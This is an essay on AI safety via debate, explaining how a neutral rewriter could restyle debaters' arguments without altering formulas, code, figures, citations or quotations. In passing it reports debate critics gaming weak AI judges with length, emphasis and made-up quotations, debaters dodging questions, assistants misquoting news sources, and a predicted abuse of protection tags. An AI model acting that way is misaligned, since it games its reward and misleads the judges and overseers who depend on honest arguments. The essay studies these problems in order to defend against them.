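# Keeping formulas, code, figures and quotations intact when debate arguments are rewritten in a neutral style

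## What a neutral rewriter does, and which passages it cannot reword

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers are too hard for a person to check unaided. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. The judge usually knows less than the debating models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the judge as either a human or a weaker, trusted model. Such judges respond to an argument's wording as well as its content. One possible remedy is to have another trusted model restate every argument in plain prose before the judge reads it. This works poorly for equations, code, exact figures, citations and quotations, because their wording is part of their content.

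### Debate, the judge and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the basic game. Both debaters see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The game is used for training. A model plays it many times against a copy of itself, and afterwards it can answer questions without any debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which its inventors leave to be tested by experiment.

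Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the dispute to one point, so the judge does not have to compare everything about the two places. But if someone changed "two weeks" to "a short while", the judge could no longer tell whether the passport would arrive before the flight. Irving and colleagues also let debaters reveal small pieces of material that is too large for the judge to read, such as part of a web page. They say debate works only if the revealed piece cannot be a lie.

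Researchers test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned their consultants the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, which can teach a model to sound right. Judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, and the experts could show them brief excerpts certified as verbatim. With human experts, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the team found no difference between debate and consultancy.

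Results since then have been uneven. Debate has worked best when the debaters can read something the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, with most of the gain coming from a single critique. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time in overseeing a system 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. This was the highest rate among four oversight games, and it fell as the overseen system grew stronger. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve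 after a consultancy. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant. The most encouraging training result is from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. It then stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outlined how such training could support a formal safety argument and which assumptions still need research.

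### Why anyone would rewrite the arguments

Debate training rewards a debater for winning. In the mathematics experiment, the judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for format and length. A critic that wins votes through emphasis is therefore rewarded as much as one that wins them by finding an arithmetic slip. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. At 150 words, the critic still used bold type and emphatic language. When the team weakened the judge, the critic also used capitals and routinely made up quotations.

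In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a critic demanding that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They worry that the length cap, which the training needed to work at all, may also shut out substantive objections. A dishonest critic concerns them less, because only the solver's first answer matters after training.

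Other AI judges show similar preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges preferred the version of an answer with markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold) 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for human annotators. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired strong scientific ideas in plain prose with weaker ideas presented more impressively. Four general-purpose judges scored the stronger idea higher in only 55.4% of the pairs.

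*Judging the Judges* recommends either normalising the formatting beforehand or telling the judge to disregard it. Telling the judge looks like the weaker option on Ji and colleagues' evidence, where a prompt to consider the influence of style raised the 55.4% to only 57.1%. A trained add-on that labels the style of each text and tells the judge what to discount raised it to 89.9%. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the judge decides a second time after reading an analysis of its possible biases. Unlike rewriting, methods of this sort leave the debater's text alone and so put no figure or quotation at risk. But the judge still reads the persuasive wording, and a debater in training can keep searching for wording that works.

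A neutral rewriter removes that wording first. It is a trusted model that restates each debater's argument in a house style, a fixed set of rules for wording, tone and layout that applies to both sides. It removes boasts, insults, capitals and bold type but keeps the claims, reasons and evidence. Models can do this fairly well on ordinary prose. Two annotators compared 40 of Ji and colleagues' scientific ideas with versions stripped of rhetoric and found the substance intact in 95% of the pairs.

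Rewriting will not make up for a judge's inability to follow the argument. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) converted 72 student mathematics answers that an AI judge had badly misgraded into a standard format, and 88.9% stayed badly misgraded. Rewriting also does little to prevent evasion. *Writeup*, an early progress report on debate experiments, describes dishonest debaters who dodged precise questions and took control of the "narrative flow". Debaters do much of this by choosing what to talk about, and a rewriter that keeps every claim leaves that choice unchanged.

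Rewriting may stop being safe when it adds or removes quotations. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), two AI auditors compared restyled answers with the originals. For every kind of restyling except one, between 83% and 100% of the rewrites kept the substance. The exception used quotations to lend an answer authority, and only 6% of those rewrites passed. That figure is rough, because the auditors agreed with each other in just 55% of those cases. The likeliest explanation is that a quotation is part of what an answer asserts, so adding or removing one changes the substance.

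### One speech, before and after

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a company should replace the old index of its database. One of them makes the following invented speech, in which the manual, the measurements and Rao's paper are invented too:

> The benchmark is devastating for my opponent. The new index answered in 0.84 s against 2.10 s, a crushing 60% cut. The manual itself admits 'the old index is slow on unsorted input'. Cost grows as T(n) = c n log n, as Rao (2024) proved, and one line, rows.sort(key=slow_legacy_key), shows why.

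A neutral rewriter might produce this, with the parts it had to copy exactly in bold:

> The benchmark is evidence against the opposing answer. The new index answered in **0.84 s**, compared with **2.10 s** for the old one, a reduction of **60%**. The manual states **'the old index is slow on unsorted input'**. **Rao (2024)** proved that cost grows as **T(n) = c n log n**. The line **rows.sort(key=slow_legacy_key)** shows the reason.

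The rewriter has removed "devastating", "crushing" and "itself admits". It has kept "proved", although that is a strong word, because "argued" would make a weaker claim about Rao's paper. The bold parts are protected passages, which the rewriter may not reword, so they reach the judge exactly as the debater typed them. They make up 112 of the original speech's 293 characters (38%), counting spaces, units and quotation marks.

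Formulas, code, figures and quotations are also the parts that a judge has the best chance of checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes that a person accept a model's claim only once it has passed enough checks, each with a known chance of exposing a falsehood, however convincing the explanation sounds. A reader can look for a quotation in the manual, recompute a percentage or run a line of code, but has no comparable way to check a phrase like "a crushing cut".

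### Why the five kinds resist rewording

**Quotations.** Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to refer to a person, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to describe the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives an example in which replacing a mentioned word with a synonym makes a true sentence false. 'Bachelor' has eight letters, but 'unmarried man' does not, although the two expressions mean the same. Theorists of quotation agree on very little, but according to the entry, any adequate theory must explain this failure of substitution or explain it away.

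Most quotations in a debate both use and mention the quoted words, which the entry calls mixed quotation. The debater uses the manual's words to assert that the old index is slow, and mentions them to assert that the manual contains those words. Suppose the rewriter puts 'the previous index performs poorly on unordered data' between the quotation marks. This roughly preserves the claim about the index but makes the claim about the manual false, and a program that searches the source for the quotation will not find it. The judge would then see a fabricated quotation from an honest debater.

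**Formulas.** A formula depends on its symbols and on their arrangement. In T(n) = c n log n, T is the cost, n the number of rows and c a constant that depends on the machine. The formula makes a definite prediction about what happens when the number of rows doubles:

T(2n) / T(n) = 2 (1 + log 2 / log n)

Under the formula, going from 1,000 rows to 2,000 multiplies the cost by about 2.2, whatever the value of c. The paraphrase "cost rises steeply with size" gives no number, and "cost rises with the square of the size" gives a factor of 4. Small slips do as much damage as loose paraphrase. Dropping the first n from the right-hand side leaves c log n, which describes a cost that hardly grows, and a reader who isn't looking for the change could easily miss it.

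Rewording code can change what it does, even when the edit looks like tidying. In Python, `rows.sort(key=slow_legacy_key)` sorts the existing list, while the similar-looking `sorted(rows, key=slow_legacy_key)` makes a new sorted list and leaves the old one in its original order. A rewriter might also see "slow" as loaded language and shorten the function's name to `legacy_key`, but the program would then stop with an error if no function had that name. Renaming is safe when it changes every occurrence of the name, but if a debater shows only one line, the rewriter can't change the others.

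**Exact figures.** A figure has a value, a unit and a degree of precision. The 60% cut in the speech follows from the two times, since 0.84 s is 40% of 2.10 s. Rounding the times to 0.8 s and 2.1 s implies a cut of 62%, and "about one second against two" implies 50%. Either version would not match the stated 60%, and the opponent could point that out. Adding digits is also risky, because 0.840 s implies a more precise measurement than anyone made. Some changes of form, such as 0.84 s to 840 ms, are harmless if the rewriter converts correctly and keeps the precision.

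A neutral rewriter can change a citation's format, for example by replacing "Rao (2024)" with a numbered reference, as long as the new form identifies the same paper. It can't substitute "a recent proof", which identifies no paper, or "Rao (2023)", which identifies a different paper or none. Either change would leave the judge and the opponent unable to check whether Rao proved what the debater claims.

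Copying all five kinds of passage untouched avoids the risk that rewording them will falsify the argument, but it leaves places where style can survive. In the invented speech, "slow" gets through twice, once in the manual's sentence and once in the name of a function. The manual's "slow" is testimony of a kind, since the manual's writers chose the word. The function's "slow" shows only that a programmer chose that name, and the programmer may have been the debater. A debater rewarded for winning would have reason to move its emphasis into such passages once the rewriter had removed it everywhere else. This is a prediction from the incentive rather than an experimental finding, though the critic that made up quotations to sway a weakened judge gives it some support.

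## What language models change when they rewrite text that contains exact content

The simplest way to protect a formula or a quotation is to tell the rewriting model not to change it, and a capable model will usually follow the instruction. But the judge sees only the rewritten argument, so even a rare error can go unnoticed and decide a debate. The best evidence on how often models make such errors comes from related tasks: editing work documents, repairing code, restating patients' accounts of their symptoms, rewriting scientific abstracts and answering questions about the news. Only the code experiment compared prompts with and without an instruction to preserve the original, and the instruction removed about a third of the unnecessary changes.

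### Edits that should cancel out

Measuring the damage a model does to a document is hard because someone has to work out what a correct edit would look like. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by using edits that a second edit can undo. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it is given those files and told to merge them in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is an error from one of the two steps.

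Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, applies this method to 52 kinds of real documents, including ledgers, recipes, subtitles, music notation and Python code. For each kind, a program splits the original and the returned version into parts and scores how well they match, with 100 for a perfect match. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. The score measures whether the content stayed the same, which is a less strict test than requiring identical characters.

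Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten of these round trips in a row (20 edits). The table shows the three strongest models and one older one. A serious failure is a round trip that lowered the document's score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious failure in the first 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% |
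| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% |

The scores after two edits matter more here, since a neutral rewriter handles each argument once. But they are averages. Most round trips returned a nearly perfect document, while a few went badly wrong, and these serious failures accounted for about 80% of everything lost. A neutral rewriter that behaved this way would be hard to vet by sampling. If 6.5% of its rewrites contained a serious error, someone who checked ten of them would have about an even chance of finding none.

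After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98 on Python, the level that Laban and colleagues count as ready for use. Python was the only one of the 52 kinds of document on which most models reached that level, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on only 11. The likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model for handling code correctly during training, because running a program shows whether it still works. Laban and colleagues note that models tend to do best where such rewards are possible. The models also did better on repetitive, tightly structured documents, such as files describing molecules or chess games, than on documents with a varied vocabulary. Earnings statements, which are full of exact figures, were among the harder kinds. A rewriter may therefore be more dependable with a debater's code than with the debater's figures, although the benchmark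 used whole files and a debater may show only a line or two.

Weaker models lost content mainly by deleting it, whereas frontier models mainly corrupted it. Laban and colleagues told the two apart by counting the items in each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after a round trip. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption, meaning items that were still there but wrong. This is probably because the better models have mostly stopped leaving things out, so wrong details make up more of their remaining errors. Corruption is harder to spot by eye than deletion, because a ledger entry with the wrong amount looks like all the others and doesn't change the number of entries.

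These edits, which include splitting, merging, sorting and converting, are much harder than restyling. Models did worse on tasks that reorganised a whole document than on local changes to wording. The documents were also long, running to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant material alongside. A 150-word critique of the kind Kenton and colleagues allowed in their debate training is about 200 tokens. Within the benchmark, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 after two edits on documents of 1,000 tokens, but 90.1 on documents of 10,000. One restyling of a short argument should therefore do less damage than the table suggests.

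The scores are also dated. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for the version of GPT 4o in the table to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, in March 2026. Newer models have probably improved again. In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft, which employs the researchers, describes the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and points out that production systems can limit the damage with verification loops and specialised software. That is a reason to put a checking program after the rewriter. But four models scored about 6 points lower after 20 edits when they had general-purpose tools for reading files, writing files and running code. A short script can change one line and leave the rest of a file alone, but the models more often wrote the files out themselves.

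### What an instruction to preserve the original achieves

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured how far models go beyond the change they need to make. They took 400 short Python functions that worked and planted one or two small bugs in each, so they knew the smallest possible repair. In half the cases, it was a change to a single name, keyword or symbol. They then compared each model's repair with that minimum:

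E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the broken function, G is the smallest repair and M is the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the number of names, keywords and symbols that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 50 of these units and needs one changed. The smallest repair has a distance of 0.02. If the model changes 11 units, its repair has a distance of 0.22, so the excess, E, is 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20.

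When the prompt asked only for a fix, the average excess among successful repairs was 0.195, close to that example. Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced it to 0.131. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings, including from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort. The share of repairs that passed the tests also rose by 2.3 percentage points. Every rewriter's prompt should therefore include such an instruction, although even with it the average repair changed about an eighth of the function unnecessarily.

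Some of the extra edits are reasonable, because some bugs have more than one sensible fix. But when Zhu and colleagues had 100 heavily edited repairs audited, 82.3% of the clear cases contained needless changes. In one function with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including new checks on the input and new handling of missing values. Both this version and the one-line repair passed all five tests. A rewritten program can therefore pass its tests even though it is no longer the program the debater cited.

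Neither longer reasoning nor a larger model reliably stopped the excess editing. Among the open Qwen coding models, the average excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version. But models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly left the surrounding code alone without being asked, while GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort had more than four times its excess. Training also helped. After reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues measured an excess of 0.050 on kinds of bug that the training had not covered. So the choice and training of the rewriter may matter at least as much as the wording of its prompt.

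A neutral rewriter has less reason to change code than a model whose job is to repair it, so its error rate should be lower. A medical experiment is closer to neutral rewriting, and its instruction was stricter. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 cases from medical exam questions in three voices: a clinician's, a patient's shaped by worries about money and work, and a patient's shaped by family and tradition. Open models then answered the exam questions, and on average they were 9.8 points less accurate when the facts came in a patient's voice.

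Singh and colleagues then had each model restate the account in plain clinical prose and answer from its own restatement. This cut the gap to 4.7 points and raised accuracy on the patients' voices by 3.9 points. Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Removing the style helped more than telling the models to disregard it, which supports the basic idea of a neutral rewriter.

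The models did not fully follow the instructions to keep the age, every number and every symptom, and to add nothing. In 34% of the rewrites of patients' accounts, they stated a numerical age that was not in the account, and half of those ages were off by eight years or more. They added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the source to 29% of the rewrites from the money-and-work voice, 19% from the family-and-tradition voice and 8% from sources already in clinical prose. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts in the clinical accounts but only 84% and 81% of those in the two patients' voices.

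The difference between 8% and 29% suggests that the models invented details to fit the format of a clinical case summary, which normally gives an age and a set of measurements. When the patient had left these out, the models often filled them in. A house style for debates could have the same effect if it called for, say, a sample size after every experimental result. It would be safer to ask only for plain wording, without listing what an argument should contain.

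About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, which the models had presumably seen in training. If a rewriter added a recalled figure to a debate argument, the figure might be true, but the debater would get credit for evidence it never offered.

The models in the experiment were all small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and their invention rates ranged from 5% to 39%. A frontier model would probably invent less. But the experiment shows that "add nothing" can fail in a large share of rewrites, and that someone has to measure the failure rate for the model in use.

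### Numbers and notation in scientific abstracts

Scientific writing contains most of the kinds of passage that a debate would need to keep intact. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They made the rewrites to test software that detects AI-written text, but they also checked how the content had changed. On average, between 74.8% and 90.4% of the numbers in an abstract reappeared in its rewrite, depending on the model.

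Those averages are inflated because about a third of the abstracts contained no numbers and automatically scored 100%. Without them, the range is roughly 63% to 86%. The measure also misses some preserved numbers, since it treats 0.37 as lost if the rewrite has 37%. The procedure itself made losses more likely, because the models first reduced each abstract to a list of key points and then expanded the list into a new abstract, and no part of the prompt asked them to keep the numbers. These figures are best read as a measure of how well models preserve numbers when they rewrite from the gist of a text.

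Two people compared 80 rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick with the originals and took notes, which Nakajima and Mizuno sorted into 11 recurring patterns of changed content. Both readers had independently noticed three of the patterns: abbreviations that had lost their definitions, changed notation and dropped details. Some changes kept the meaning, such as writing the symbols "π → π*" as "pi to pi*" or the unit mA/cm² as mA cm⁻². Other changes altered the meaning. One rewrite left out the name of a laboratory method, another described a titration that the original never mentioned, and a third turned a finding about Eurasians into one about Europeans and East Asians. The readers were looking for patterns, so their notes do not record how often each one occurred.

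Lighter rewriting does less harm. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) covers everyday requests such as correcting the grammar of a scientific claim or making it read more smoothly. It reports that annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. So careful restyling will usually keep the sense of an argument, but a person comparing the two versions may not be able to identify the exceptions.

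### Quotations in answers about the news

News organisations have studied how AI models handle quotations because a misquotation damages the outlet being quoted. In February 2025, the BBC published an audit of four AI assistants. According to Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, the BBC found that 13% of the quotations attributed to its articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited.

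The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC followed this in October with a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. The 12% is not directly comparable with the BBC's earlier 13%, because it is a share of answers, some with several quotations, while the BBC's figure is a share of quotations.

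In one of the altered quotations, Perplexity toned down emotive language much as a neutral rewriter might. The leader of a British trade union had told the BBC that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity kept the quotation marks and the £8,000, but changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and "with no mitigation" to "without any compensation". A program that checked only the numbers would miss these changes.

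In other cases the meaning changed too. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU were "not up for negotiation", which Perplexity changed to "remain unmet". Gemini's description of Hungary's Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" was not in the source it cited. ChatGPT quoted the words "balanced and fair" correctly but attributed them to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of the speaker, his economy minister Yulia Svyrydenko.

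The audits show that a model can put its own words between quotation marks without giving the reader any sign of it. The assistants were composing answers from material they had found, and the prompts did not tell them to copy quotations exactly, so the audits don't measure how well a model follows that instruction. The audits are also old by the standards of the field. The EBU answers date from May and June 2025 and came from the free versions of the assistants.

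### Dropped, altered, added and moved

The errors in all these tasks fall into four groups. A rewriter can drop a protected passage, alter it, add a new one, or move one so that it supports a different claim. A program can catch most of these errors by listing the protected passages in each text and comparing the lists character for character. The table shows an example of each error, based on the invented speech about the database index. The figures in that speech were 0.84 s for the new index, 2.10 s for the old one and a cut of 60%.

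| Error | Example | Is an original passage missing from the rewrite? | Does the rewrite contain a new passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | "2.10 s" disappears | Yes | No |
| Altered | "60%" becomes "62%" | Yes | Yes |
| Added | "on 50,000 rows" appears | No | Yes |
| Moved | The old index gets "0.84 s" and the new one "2.10 s" | No | No |

The program has to compare the original and the rewrite in both directions. If it only checks that every original passage is still in the rewrite, it will miss additions such as the doses and vital signs in the clinical rewrites. It also has to count repetitions. Nakajima and Mizuno's measure counts each distinct number once, so if a number occurs twice in the original and the rewrite drops one occurrence, the number still counts as kept.

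The comparison will flag some harmless changes, such as mA/cm² rewritten as mA cm⁻², which means the same. These flags cause little trouble when the rule is to copy protected passages exactly, because the program can put the original back.

A larger gap is that the comparison misses additions and omissions in ordinary words. One of the scientific rewrites added a titration, which the comparison would miss if the rewriter described it without figures, because the description would contain no protected passage. The comparison would also miss a lost qualifier, such as the "weakly" that another rewrite removed from a reported increase.

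The comparison can't detect a passage that has moved, because every character is still there. Checking the order of the passages helps less than one might expect. If the original gives 0.84 s for the new index and then 2.10 s for the old one, "The old index answered in 0.84 s, compared with 2.10 s for the new one" is false but keeps the figures in order, while "The old index took 2.10 s and the new one 0.84 s" is true but reverses them. Placeholders wouldn't solve the problem either, since a rewriter can put a placeholder in the wrong sentence as easily as a number. ChatGPT made this kind of error when it wrongly attributed a quotation to Zelensky. A program that searched the article for "balanced and fair" would have found the phrase and missed the error.

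Catching a moved passage takes a checker that can identify which claim the passage supports. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes one for polished scientific papers. An AI model is given the original paper and each proposed edit. It accepts the edit only if the claims keep their strength, the numbers, citations and attributions stay the same, no evidence is added or removed, and nothing has moved in from another paragraph. Those conditions cover all four errors in principle, but it is less certain that a model can apply them reliably. When Laban and colleagues tested general-purpose similarity measures on their documents, including ratings by GPT 5.4, none accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs.

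## Setting protected passages aside and putting them back

Keeping protected passages away from the rewriting model is safer than telling the model to leave them alone. A program can replace each passage in the speech with a unique placeholder, then put the original back once the model has rewritten the rest. Translation programs have handled formulas this way for years, and privacy tools do the same with names. Dropped and altered passages are easy to catch because the program only has to count the placeholders.

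### The procedure

1. A program finds every equation, piece of code, figure, citation and quotation in the debater's speech.
2. It stores each passage in a table, exactly as typed, and leaves a unique token in its place.
3. The neutral rewriter restates the remaining prose in the house style and copies each token once.
4. The program checks that every token appears exactly once and that the new prose contains no other figures, formulas, code, citations or quotations.
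5. It replaces each token with the stored passage.
6. It compares the protected passages in the finished text with the originals, character by character.
7. If either check fails, it sends the speech back to the rewriter with a description of the error. After a set number of failures, it gives the judge the original wording.

The invented speech about the database index has seven protected passages. After the second step, the rewriter would receive this:

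> The benchmark is devastating for my opponent. The new index answered in {FIGURE-1} against {FIGURE-2}, a crushing {FIGURE-3} cut. The manual itself admits {QUOTE-4}. Cost grows as {FORMULA-5}, as {CITATION-6} proved, and one line, {CODE-7}, shows why.

It might return this:

> The benchmark is evidence against the opposing answer. The new index answered in {FIGURE-1}, compared with {FIGURE-2} for the old one, a reduction of {FIGURE-3}. The manual states {QUOTE-4}. {CITATION-6} proved that cost grows as {FORMULA-5}. The line {CODE-7} shows the reason.

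Every token appears once, so the rewrite passes the first check. The citation now comes before the formula. This does no harm, so the program should count the tokens but ignore their order. Restoring the passages then gives the same neutral version of the speech as before.

Suppose the rewriter had written "The new index was faster, a reduction of {FIGURE-3}". The sentence reads well, but both times are missing. *From Tool Use to Technological Agency* (2026) uses a similar case to teach translators. The English text "Delete {count} files?" becomes a fluent Catalan question about deleting the selected files, without the number. A reader could easily overlook the loss, but an automatic check flagged it.

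The fourth step also checks for additions. Every exact passage should have been replaced with a token before the rewrite, so any digit in the new prose was either invented by the rewriter or missed by the detector.

The second comparison is useful because the software around the model can also change text. The parser in the translation program LaTeXMT (Hoy, Frontull and Moser, 2025) turns every kind of space and line break into a plain space. That rarely matters in a sentence, but it can break a Python program, which depends on line breaks and indentation.

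Hoy and colleagues first used a number between two underscores as a token, but when two tokens stood side by side, as in `_1__2_`, the translation model sometimes dropped one of the middle underscores. They switched to a token that starts and ends with different characters. The program should choose tokens that don't occur in the speech, or a debater could type one to upset the count. It should also never guess what a damaged token stood for. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in a private table and it passes further checks. Placeholders that the model has rewritten or made up stay unresolved.

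Using the original wording when a rewrite fails protects the content but also keeps the debater's style. A debater rewarded for winning would then have a reason to write speeches that the rewriter can't process. Making the last attempt sentence by sentence can limit this, because only the sentences that fail keep their original wording.

### Finding the passages

Every later step depends on identifying the protected passages. The debater can tag them while writing, or a parser can find them afterwards by looking for patterns such as digits, quotation marks and code punctuation.

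Parsers work best on text that already has formal markings. In LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical papers, dollar signs or named blocks show where a formula starts and stops. A parser still needs a default for blocks it doesn't recognise. LaTeXMT treats their contents as prose, so it tried to translate the inside of a `longtable`, a type of table missing from its list, and the resulting file would not compile. *LaTeXTrans* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to decide whether each unfamiliar block needs translating.

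A speech in plain text has fewer markings. In "Cost grows as T(n) = c n log n, as Rao (2024) proved", only a comma shows where the formula ends. Single quotation marks look like apostrophes, so a simple rule would end the quotation 'the old index doesn't sort its input' after "doesn". Some cases are hard even for a person. "Twice as fast" is an exact claim without a digit, and quotation marks around one word may express doubt instead of quoting anyone.

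Numbers are especially ambiguous. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues examined 1,000 online tutoring sessions from which the provider's software had removed personal information. In 65% of the redacted messages, the software had removed something that wasn't personal, often part of a calculation. One message had probably read "9351 / 7 = 1335.8571" before the software deleted the decimals.

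Zhou and colleagues then filled the gaps with plausible text and tested several detectors on the result. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft detector that relies heavily on fixed patterns, wrongly flagged 3,386 items as dates in transcripts with only three real ones, and 344 as driving licence numbers. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly flagged 16 items as dates when told which stretches of conversation were mathematical. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of real cases found, was 0.821, compared with 0.379 for Presidio. Most of that improvement came from using a language model, since Gemini scored 0.818 without being told where the mathematics was. Gemini still missed 38% of the personal information in the mathematical stretches.

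Some of these mistakes would be harmless in a debate. If the detector labels a fraction as a date, the fraction still gets a token and comes back unchanged. Wrong boundaries are more serious. If the detector marks only ".8571" in "1335.8571", the rewriter receives "1335" followed by a token and may separate the two. If the detector misses a passage completely, the rewriter receives it as ordinary prose and may change it. The final comparison may also miss the change if the same detector draws up both lists, so a second detector that works differently should do the comparison.

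A language model can find passages that follow no fixed pattern, but it shouldn't report their positions by counting characters. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) has the model copy out each passage, and a program then finds the copy in the text. The method in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) prevents copying errors by restricting the model once it has started to copy a passage, so that it can only continue with the next piece of the input or stop.

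Debaters could settle many of the ambiguities by tagging where their formulas end and which words they are quoting. But if the program accepts every tag, a debater can protect "devastating for my opponent" and the judge will read it as written. Tagging the whole invented speech would raise its protected share from 38% to 100% and leave the rewriter nothing to change. An opponent who tagged only real figures and quotations would still have the rest of its speech rewritten, so the procedure would favour the debater who abused the tags. Training that rewards winning would probably teach debaters to abuse them.

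The program should therefore treat a tag as a request and check the tagged passage before protecting it. It can require a figure to consist of a number and a unit, a citation to match an entry in an agreed list, code to parse, and a quotation to occur in its source. It should also run its own detector on the untagged text, since a debater may forget a tag, or leave one out in the hope that the rewriter will make an awkward figure vaguer. A debater could still hide persuasive text in a code comment, because the code will parse whatever the comment contains, so the program may also have to limit how much text a debater can protect.

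### How often the tokens come back

*TransLaTeX* (Lyn and Graham, 2025) compared masking with ordinary rewriting by converting 100 LaTeX documents to the layout of a particular conference. With masking, every placeholder came back with the right content, a score of 1.00. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the full text without masking, the score was 0.88 for simply formatted drafts and 0.85 for papers in another layout. Lyn and Graham don't explain how they scored placeholders for a method that has none, but presumably they counted the stretches of text that survived.

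The perfect score depends heavily on a check in the published procedure, which releases a document only if all its placeholders are intact. When Lyn and Graham turned off this check, the score fell to 0.92 and the share of documents that compiled fell from about 95% to 84%. Masking alone therefore produced between a third and a half of the improvement over ordinary rewriting, and the check produced the rest.

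TransLaTeX masks the prose, so its model sees little except placeholders and the layout commands it has to edit. A neutral rewriter of debate arguments instead has to mask the formulas and figures and build new sentences around the placeholders. The score of 0.92 is therefore only a rough guide to how many placeholders a rewriter would keep.

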